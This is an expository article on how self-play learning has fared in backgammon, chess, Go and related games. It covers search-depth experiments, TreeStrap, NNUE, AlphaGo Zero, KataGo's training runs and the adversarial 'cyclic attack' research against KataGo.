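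The two sides were closer on the wider question than their exchange suggests. In 1995, Tesauro had already credited the dice with making the program explore and with bringing even random games to an end. He also wrote that a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which makes the chances easier to learn, and that a weighted sum of the raw board already plays better than a human beginner. He guessed that such a sum might play much worse than a beginner in chess or Go, and that games without dice would need another source of randomness. This forecast concerned one method, and the later results in chess and Go bear on it.

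### How much room is left

By 2002, TD-Gammon with a little lookahead played better than the best humans, according to Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), and at least two other neural-network programs seemed to as well.

Self-play in backgammon has reached plateaus well below the best level. Tesauro could not tell whether his 1992 networks had stopped improving or only slowed down, but larger ones did better. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, notes that the developers of three new programs that year tried self-play first, found that it levelled off, and instead trained their networks on the judgements of an older program, GNU Backgammon. Strehl stayed with self-play and changed other parts of the method. His network has four hidden layers and about 560,000 weights, and training moves each estimate towards an average over all 21 possible rolls rather than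 the result of one. After about 250 million games, it beat GNU Backgammon even when that program looked a move ahead and his did not.

At that point the network seemed to have stopped improving, but Strehl trained it for another 500 million games. Over five equal stages, it gained 2.6, 1.6, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5 thousandths of a point per game. In a separate experiment, nearly doubling the number of weights gained 16 thousandths.

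Shrinking gains could mean that the recipe is exhausted or that the program is close to perfect play. Telling these apart requires an estimate of the program's remaining errors. The usual measure is the average loss per decision, in points, multiplied by 500. The highest human title, which only two living players hold, requires a score of 2.5 or lower, or a loss of at most 0.005 points per decision. Strehl's network scores 0.80 without lookahead and 0.29 when it looks two turns ahead, a loss of about 0.0006 points per decision. If the measure is right, even a perfect player could gain only that much more per decision. Most of the slowdown at the top would then occur with any recipe, because so little improvement is possible.

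The measure relies on another program, however, because nobody has solved backgammon, which has more than 10²⁰ positions. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* reports a 2012 study of 500 games in which the best setting of the program eXtreme Gammon lost only about 4 points in all. The study measured these losses by having the same program play out each disputed position many times. By that standard, the reference answers from the 2010 version of the study contained more than 6 points of errors, so errors in the reference answers can be as large as those they are meant to detect.

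Strong programs also still play badly in some rare positions. Strehl found that about twice in a million games, his network and its opponent reached a complicated position that both evaluated badly. Backgammon players may offer to double the stakes, and in these games both sides kept doing so. His network won one of them at a stake of 2²⁷, or about 134 million points. Self-play gives little practice in such positions because strong players seldom reach them.

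## Chess: deeper search and self-taught evaluation

Chess has no dice, and a single overlooked capture can lose a game that was going well. Chess programs therefore look much further ahead than TD-Gammon did. Where the search stops, they still need an evaluation, a formula that scores a position without looking further. People expected that deeper search would soon stop improving play, and that a program could not learn a good evaluation by playing against itself.

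### The value of one more ply

Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so examining every move would multiply the work by 35 with each ply. *Alpha-beta search* avoids most of this work by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. Lai (2015) explains in *Giraffe* that, at best, this reduces the multiplier to its square root, or about 6.

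The prediction about depth appears in Gillogly (1981), *Limitations of brute-force programs*, a post to an early internet discussion group. Jim Gillogly's program TECH played at the level of a weak club player, and adding half an hour to a two-hour time limit still raised its rating by about 80 points. Gillogly presumed that the gains would "start topping out a few rating classes farther up". Searching two plies deeper took TECH 25 times as much computing, or about five times per ply. Even if every ply raised the rating by the same amount, each further gain would therefore take about five times as much computing as the last. It was an open question whether the gain per ply would also shrink.

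In 1982, Ken Thompson tested this by having Belle, then the computer world champion, play copies of itself that searched exactly one ply less. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises the results. Thompson ran five matches of 20 games each, at depths of 3 to 8 plies. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, and the 4-ply version scored 5½ against the 5-ply version. The average gain was 246 Elo points per ply, with no sign of a decline. In a second experiment, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. Experiments with other programs over the next 15 years also gave about 200 points per ply.

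Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, doubted that chess was so different from checkers and Othello, where extra plies were clearly losing value. In their own 80-game matches with a program called The Turk, the deeper side's score even rose from 6 plies onwards. They argued that programs at these depths made so many errors, and played such long games against themselves, that the declining value of extra plies was hidden.

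A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the shallower program has a 10% chance on each move of making a mistake that the deeper one can punish. Over 60 moves, it will make at least one such mistake in 99.8% of games. If an extra ply for both sides halves the chance to 5%, the figure falls only to 95%, so the match score hardly changes. In 30-move games, the same change would lower the figure from 96% to 79%, a much more noticeable drop.

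Heinz raised a simpler objection, that nobody had played enough games. If the deeper program scores 15 points out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true expected score runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Samples this small could hide diminishing returns or falsely suggest them, as may have happened in one match between 9-ply and 8-ply programs. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

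He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, and had it play each opening twice with colours reversed. He also ran a control match between identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%. The depths are nominal, because Fritz still cut some lines short and extended others. Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000 games, and Haworth (2002) reported the final figures in *Self-play*. The last column below is calculated from them.

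| Depths in plies | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain | Deeper side's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 81% |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 81% |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 76% |
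| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 75% |

The gain per ply roughly halved over this range. Haworth put the confidence that the decline is real above 99.9%, higher than Heinz's own analysis had. Game length cannot explain the decline, since games averaged between 63 and 68 moves throughout Heinz's first set of matches.

More frequent draws explain a good part of the decline, though. Between the 6-ply and 10-ply matches, the gain from an extra ply fell from 159 to 115 Elo points, but the deeper side still won about 81% of decisive games. There were fewer decisive games, and the deeper side's share of them fell only in the last two matches. A smaller Elo gain can therefore mean that the extra ply finds fewer better moves, or that better moves change the result less often.

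Another kind of experiment measures, without playing games, how often searching one more ply changes the program's choice of move. In 1997, the program Crafty still changed its move in 15% to 17% of positions at depths of 9 to 14 plies, with hardly any decline, and Heinz found the same with his own program up to 16 plies. Steenhuisen repeated the experiment in 2005 with thousands of positions, going as deep as 20 plies, and found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth. Guid and Bratko (2007) compared three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of decline depends partly on the quality of the evaluation, so a better evaluation can change the value of another ply.

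Gillogly was right that the gains would shrink, but the twelfth ply still added 84 points, at a level of play much more than a few rating classes above TECH's. In a later forum thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, enthusiasts were betting on the size of the gains. One estimated that doubling thinking time added about 70 points and expected that to fall to 50 by 2017.

### Early attempts to learn an evaluation

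The doubts about self-taught evaluation came mostly from programmers who had seen it fail. Scott (1997), who ran a website about learning programs, wrote that neither of the two popular ideas, self-play and learning from grandmaster games, had worked well in chess yet.

Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, written at Carnegie Mellon, combined the two. It described each position by 175 hand-written features, according to the web page *NeuroChess*. One network learned from 120,000 grandmaster games how chess positions develop, and this knowledge helped train a second network to evaluate positions. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that after a further 2,400 training games, NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against the free program GNU Chess when both searched two plies. When trained without the first network, it won 10%.

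In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver suggested why TD-Gammon's success had not carried over. Besides the dice and the smoothness of backgammon positions, they noted that a backgammon program can beat people while looking only one move ahead. In chess, it is very hard to tell from the current position alone whether a piece is about to be captured, so a program needs deep search. That means evaluating many positions quickly, and they thought neural networks were too slow to do it.

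Their program, KnightCap, evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features. It learned the weights through TD-Leaf, a version of temporal-difference learning that works on the positions at the end of the best line the search finds. They gave the pieces standard values, set every other weight to zero and let it play on a free internet chess server. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master, in three days and 308 games. It levelled off there, mainly because it had no store of opening moves and kept playing into the same weak lines. Once it could learn openings, it reached 2400 to 2500 on a second server, where ratings ran 200 to 250 points higher.

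KnightCap did much worse when it learned from self-play. After 600 such games from the same starting point, it lost to the internet-trained version by 89 points to 11, a gap of about 360 Elo points. Baxter and colleagues gave two reasons. A program that makes no random choices keeps playing nearly the same game against itself. Human opponents also steered KnightCap into positions that it misjudged and that mattered against strong players, and self-play seldom reached those positions.

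This was weak evidence that self-play had a low ceiling, since TD-Gammon had played hundreds of thousands of games and KnightCap only 600. At about the same time, Beal and Smith added some random moves to self-play, and their program learned piece values at least as good as the traditional ones within 2,000 games. KnightCap's starting weights also mattered a great deal, even against human opponents. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight, including the queen's, to the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 internet games.

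### Training an evaluation towards a deeper search

Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009), in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, kept the weighted sum and the self-play, and changed what the program learned from each game. One of them was Alan Blair, who with Pollack had expected TD-Gammon's methods to fail in other games. Their best method, TreeStrap, works as follows:

1. Score the current position s with the present formula, H(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … Suppose the result is +1.0, an advantage of one pawn.
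2. Search D plies ahead, score the positions at the end with the same formula, and work backwards to get a value V(s). Suppose the search finds that the player must lose a knight, so that V(s) is −2.0.
3. Take the difference, δ = V(s) − H(s) = −3.0, and change each weight by η δ fᵢ(s), where η is a small learning rate. If η is 0.01, a feature with the value 1, such as having a knight on the edge of the board, loses 0.03 of its weight.
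4. Do the same for every other position in the search tree, because the search has produced a value for each of those too.
5. Play the best move and start again.

Alpha-beta search gives only an upper or lower bound for most positions in the tree. If the search shows that a position is worth at most −1 and the formula gives +0.5, TreeStrap lowers the formula's score. If the formula already gives −2, TreeStrap leaves the score unchanged.

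As in Samuel's program, the search evaluates positions more accurately than the formula because it applies the rules. It also scores a checkmate as a win regardless of the weights, so learning can start even when the weights are random and every other score is meaningless.

The next search is then better because it uses the improved formula to score the positions where it stops. If the new formula matched the old D-ply search exactly, searching k plies with it would be the same as searching k + D plies with the old one. With D = 4, three perfect rounds would make a 4-ply search as good as a 16-ply search with the original formula. In practice, each round falls well short of this, because a weighted sum can learn that knights on the edge tend to get into trouble but not that this particular knight will be lost in three moves. Learning levels off when the formula cannot express the remaining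 differences between its scores and the search's, as happened with Samuel's list of features.

A closer match also doesn't guarantee better play. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, trained a simple backgammon evaluation with temporal-difference learning. At one stage, the error in its estimates fell by half while its results against a benchmark program kept getting worse. This fits Tesauro's example of accurate estimates in the wrong order.

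TreeStrap differs from Samuel's method and TD-Leaf in two main ways. Those methods learn from only one position per search and discard the rest of the tree, including strange positions that a search has to evaluate but that rarely occur in real games. They also take their target from the search at the next turn, after the opponent has replied. That target is misleading if the opponent has just blundered, and both sides blunder constantly in early self-play.

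Veness and colleagues compared the methods in Meep, a program with 1,812 features. Each version started from small random weights, learned only from self-play and used a small set of openings to keep the games varied. On a scale that put the untrained program at 250, the best TD-Leaf version reached 1068 and the best TreeStrap version 2157. A version that learned from the current search, but from only one position, reached 1362. All versions had the same features, starting weights and source of opponents, so TD-Leaf's low plateau was due to its learning rule.

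That scale is not comparable with human ratings. In about 1,000 fast games at the Internet Chess Club, mostly against people, the self-taught Meep was rated between 1950 and 2197, or weak master level. A version trained against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, was about 150 points better. Training against a strong opponent still helped, but much less than it had helped KnightCap.

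Meep's features still came from people. Lai's program Giraffe replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that formed its own features and learned through self-play with TD-Leaf. A second network learned to guess good moves without looking ahead, and placed the best move among its top three 70% of the time. Giraffe reached roughly the level of an International Master, a title that requires a rating of 2400. Lai found that its evaluation was about as good as those of the leading programs, which contained thousands of lines of hand-tuned code, but Giraffe was still far weaker than those programs overall.

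Two years later, AlphaZero learned chess from random play and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which showed that self-play could produce a strong chess evaluation.

### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Baxter and colleagues had ruled out neural networks because they were slow. In 2018, Yu Nasu introduced a network that was fast enough for conventional search programs, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Its name, NNUE, stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. The first layer is large and the rest are small. The first layer's inputs record only which piece stands on which square, so a typical move changes just a few of them. Instead of recomputing the whole layer, the program subtracts the contribution of the piece's old square and adds that of the new one.

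Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020, which raised its rating by about 80 to 100 points in the developers' tests. The developers trained the first networks on a huge number of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching. This is the same idea as TreeStrap, with a network in place of the weighted sum. By early 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation completely.

Later Stockfish networks also learned from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that began in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method. Stockfish's progress since then has therefore not come purely from teaching itself, although Leela did learn through self-play.

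In each of Leela's major training runs, a network started from random weights, improved quickly and then plateaued, and the developers eventually began another run with different settings or a larger network. The main network of 2019 had 20 blocks of layers with 256 filters each, and the next run grew to 30 blocks with 384. The developers then replaced this type of network with transformers, the design behind language models. In early 2024, they reported that their best transformer, choosing moves without any search, was nearly 300 points stronger than their best network of the older type, while using fewer parameters and less computation. It had trained on self-play games generated by older networks, so there was more to learn from those games than the older type of network had learned.

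### Draws and the rating scale

Stockfish has kept improving too. On the volunteer-run CCRL rating list, version 17.1 from 2025 is rated 496 points above version 1.9.1 from 2010 when both run on four processors. If doubling the thinking time is worth 50 to 70 points, the older version would need about 140 to 1,000 times as long per move to match the newer one. In the developers' own tests, versions 16 (2023) and 17 (2024) each gained up to about 50 points over the previous major version, and version 18 (January 2026) gained a similar amount.

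These figures depend heavily on how often games are drawn. Suppose the stronger program wins r games for every one it loses, and a share d of all games are draws. Its score is then

score = ½ + ½ (1 − d) (r − 1) / (r + 1).

If a new program wins three games for every loss against its predecessor and half the games are drawn, it scores 62.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 89 Elo points. If 90% of the games are drawn and the ratio of wins to losses stays the same, it scores 52.5%, a lead of 17 points. Progress would then seem to have slowed to about a fifth of its former rate, even though the new program still wins three-quarters of the games that aren't drawn.

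Top programs now draw nearly all their games from ordinary openings, so the Stockfish developers test new versions from openings that already favour one side. The two versions play each opening twice, once from each side, and the developers score the two games as a pair. A version wins a pair if, for instance, it wins with the advantage and draws without it. Against version 16, version 17 won up to four and a half times as many pairs as it lost. These openings make differences in strength easier to detect again, but the published gains would be much smaller from the normal starting position.

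Chess does have a limit in principle. As Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, almost everyone believes that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect program could score only 50% against an opponent that never made a losing mistake. An opponent can avoid losing mistakes without playing perfectly, because many inferior moves still hold the draw. Ratings based on games from normal openings could therefore stop rising while programs kept improving in difficult positions.

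Tables totaling 140 terabytes record the result of perfect play from every chess position with at most seven pieces. One of the recorded wins takes 545 moves. Researchers can use the tables to count a program's mistakes in these endings exactly, without games or ratings. For positions with more pieces, the best available standard is usually another program, as in backgammon.

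## Go: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

The methods that had worked in chess did not work well in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody had written a good evaluation function, because the value of a stone depends on other stones all over the board.

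In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a strong professional with a four-stone head start, when a computer would win without one. He guessed ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*).

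Hut and Coulom forecast a date and said nothing about self-play. AlphaGo's design is clearer evidence than any dated forecast of the belief that a Go program needs human games to get started. DeepMind first trained a network to predict experts' moves, then improved a copy of it through self-play. According to *Planning in LLMs*, an essay on the AlphaGo papers, the improved copy used no search and still won 85% of its games against the program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. But the network trained only on human games was better at guiding AlphaGo's own search. DeepMind attributed this to people considering a range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to concentrate on one. So in 2016 there was some evidence that a program without human games would miss something useful.

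After AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human games, the psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different doubt. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the program's designers had built in so much knowledge that it had not really started from nothing. He did not predict a plateau, but Samuel's checkers program had plateaued because of what its designer built in, and the same could have happened in Go.

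### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which starts with random weights. Its input is the current board, the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. One output, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which gradually builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation goes as follows:

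1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, at each step taking the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
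2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it to get p and v.
3. Go back up the path and include v in the average for every move on it, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The second part of the formula is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks with each visit, so a move keeps getting visits only if its average value is good.

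To see how this improves on the network's first guess, suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and a given move gets the same value every time the search tries it.

| Move | Network's probability | Value found by search | Visits out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.0 | 24 |
| B | 30% | +0.2 | 74 |
| C | 10% | −0.1 | 2 |

After 100 simulations, move A scores 0 + 0.6 × 10/25 = 0.24 and move B scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 10/75 = 0.24, while C is just below at 0.23. The search distributes its visits to keep the scores level, and the better move needs many more visits before its score falls to that level. B has now received about three times as many visits as A, although the network initially gave A twice the probability of B.

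The shares of visits, here 24%, 74% and 2%, become the training target π for the network's move probabilities. The result of the finished game, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, becomes the target for v. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probability for each move equals that move's share of the search's visits. In the example, this term is 1.06 before training and would be 0.64 if the network matched the search. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages very large weights.

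The next search starts from the improved probabilities and values, so it goes deeper into good lines and produces better targets. TreeStrap used the same idea in chess, but AlphaGo Zero's network forms its own features, and the actual results of games correct its evaluations directly. DeepMind also took precautions against the repetitive games that had held back KnightCap. The program mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves it chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them. A new network began generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

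### Three days and forty days

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48 chips across many machines.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours. Tesauro had found the same in backgammon. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning could "perform much better" than reliance on human expertise. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*,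 Eliezer Yudkowsky counted the speed of the result as evidence for a fast takeoff.

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by thousands of points in the first day and then much more slowly. DeepMind trained a second network, twice as deep, for 40 days and 29 million games. It took 21 days to reach the level of AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the top professionals in early 2017 and that DeepMind rated at 4,858. Over the remaining 19 days it gained roughly 330 more points to finish at 5,185, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11. Its rating was still rising when DeepMind stopped training, though much more slowly than at the start.

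### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Chess and shogi allow draws, so the network learned to predict the average result rather than the chance of a win. The latest network always produced the training games, even if it hadn't beaten the previous best. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of noise.

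In *Science* in 2018, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after two. Training was this fast because it used about 5,000 AI chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. This is a lead of only about 52 Elo points because most of the games were drawn. AlphaZero won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo. In chess, it searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, which showed that a slow but accurate neural evaluation could make up for a far smaller search.

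### What DeepMind had built in

Marcus listed what people had built into AlphaGo Zero: the tree search, the rules and layout of the game, the symmetries of the Go board, and convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detectors at every point of the board. He therefore thought the system showed "the power of building in the right stuff". He suspected that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had neither rules nor search built in, would have failed at Go. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure.

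Later systems did without several items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetries and still won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though AlphaZero had trained for longer. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searched with a model of the game that it had learned from experience, and matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, "or something doing similar work", learned as well in a comparable time. Go programs have since begun to use transformers instead, but a transformer also applies the same weights at every point of the board, so it may count as something similar.

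He was right about search. The network from the 40-day run was rated 3,055 without search, about 2,100 points lower than with it. Search also produced the better targets during training.

But tree search and the rules do not limit a program's strength the way Samuel's list of features did. They do not favour any style of play, and with enough simulations the search would find the best move even with a poor network. Marcus's argument undermines the claim that AlphaGo Zero was a blank slate, but it does not settle how strong such a system can become.

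### Whether the flattening was a limit in principle

This question is easiest to answer in a game where perfect play is known. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

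Each run improved slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Larger networks levelled off at a higher strength, and the best ones on every board matched MoHex. On the 9×9 board, this took a little under three hours on one graphics processor. Only the best networks had reached the limit of the game. The small ones had reached the limit of their own training setup, although many of the curves, seen alone, would have looked like the limit of self-play.

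Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best achievable rating by about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent therefore leads by 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points, and should score about 70%. Jones gives this as about two games in three. The computation needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

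Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of computation is equivalent to a power law. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that the first beats the second. A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in computation therefore means that strength grows as computation to the power 1.25. Each further 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, so on a graph with a linear time axis the curve flattens from early on, even when nothing is obstructing progress.

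Jones also found that more search could make up for less training. Ten times as much training allowed a network to play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, so a network that had levelled off in training would still play better with more search.

In January 2021, a Go forum user suggested in the thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* why a run might level off even though search keeps improving on the network. If search makes the network 400 points stronger, but a network trained to copy the search falls 400 points short of it, the new network is exactly as strong as the old one. A larger network copies more accurately, and a longer search gives it a better player to copy, so either should restart progress. The user called this an idle thought, but it fits what happened in KataGo.

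KataGo is a free Go program by David Wu that learns in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, with additions that speed it up. For example, its network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end. It receives some hand-written features as well, so it is not purely self-taught. In a run that began in December 2019, a network of 20 blocks of layers and one of 40 learned side by side from the same games. The KataGo project published these ratings:

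| Day of self-play | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1,346 | 1,406 |
| 64 | 1,413 | 1,510 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,687 |
| 145 | 1,539 | 1,690 |
| 157 | 1,645 | 1,919 |

Between days 117 and 145, the larger network gained 3 points while Wu was trying out some outside data, with mixed results. He then cut the learning rate to about a seventh of its previous value, and the network gained 229 points in under two weeks. He attributes the gain to this cut and not to the outside data. The earlier stall was mostly due to training steps that were too large for fine adjustments. The smaller network also gained from smaller steps, but ended far below the larger one.

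Volunteers have continued the training in public since November 2020, and the same thing has happened over a longer period. In April 2024, the latest network on the KataGo site had trained on about 166 million more positions than the highest-rated one, so the extra training had brought no clear gain. A larger network arrived the next month, and the developers expected it to be by far the strongest yet for a given number of positions searched. Two years later, the top-rated network was one that a contributor had trained mostly on existing games with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in response to errors. As with Leela's transformer in chess, the old games still contained useful information that earlier training had not extracted. A bigger network led the ratings by July 2026. In November the run had reached 106 million games and 958 networks, and the developers were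 preparing to move self-play to transformers, which they describe as much stronger for the same amount of computation.

These ratings compare networks that search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow ones. The developers estimate that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so part of the gain from size disappears when the networks have equal time.

Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play, because the full-sized game is unsolved. Handicap games against people give a rough idea of its lead in points. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korean journalist 천 (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that Shin lost the first game badly and won the last by 11½ points. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*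 (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Before AI, professionals guessed that they would need about three stones against a perfect player. If they were right, KataGo may have few points left to gain in ordinary games, although three games under these conditions cannot establish that.

### A weakness that self-play missed

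Shin won the second game by keeping the position simple and protecting his lead. A program that plays Go badly found a much easier way to beat KataGo that needs no head start.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They used KataGo's own training method with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The adversary started from random weights, and as it improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo that used more search.

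The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained an adversary again.

This time the adversary found an attack called the cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attack won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

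KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and the adversary beats KataGo, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. No single rating scale can represent this cycle. There were reasons to expect self-play to prevent such cycles. In idealised form it provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players improve. In practice, KataGo trained only against opponents like itself, which had no incentive to aim for such rings of stones.

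Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that its creators had not trained it against.

Wu responded by adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained the adversary further against the updated program. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wu added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The later attacks win less often than the original did, so the extra training has probably made KataGo harder to exploit. Tseng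 and colleagues also found a quite different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. They repeatedly trained a Go program against new adversaries, and they replaced convolution with a transformer in case the network's design caused the weakness. Each defended program lost to an adversary trained specifically against it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the transformer was just short of superhuman and lost even to the original attack. KataGo's own move to transformers is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness by itself.

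A network that alternates transformer blocks with conventional ones has done better, cutting an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. The improvement may be smaller against new attacks, since earlier defences also did worse against those than against existing ones.

KataGo's published ratings could not have revealed its weakness to the cyclic attack, because they come from games among KataGo's own networks. If none of those networks plays the attack, a network that would lose to it every time loses no rating points. Ordinary self-play can leave such gaps even without a hostile opponent. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu describes a classic Go problem that modern programs all got wrong. After he trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week, using 28 GPUs, it handled the problem far better than networks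 trained on ordinary games.

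## StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Go players were surprised that KataGo could lose to a program that amateurs beat easily. In some other games, researchers expected self-play to run into such cycles because every strategy has a known counter. Games that require cooperation raised a separate problem.

### How a learner can go round in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, but version 4 is identical to version 1, and more training repeats the cycle.

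*Fictitious play* solves this by having each new version play the best move against all earlier versions, weighted equally. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Against one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, rock averages −½, scissors 0 and paper +½, so version 3 plays paper again. The program keeps changing its move, but the share of versions that play each move approaches one third. A player who mixes the moves in those proportions cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. When both players use this mixture, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

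A game is *transitive* if A always beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, pointed out that plain self-play relies on this property, since it assumes that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. They proved that the results in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss split into two parts:

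result of v against w = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

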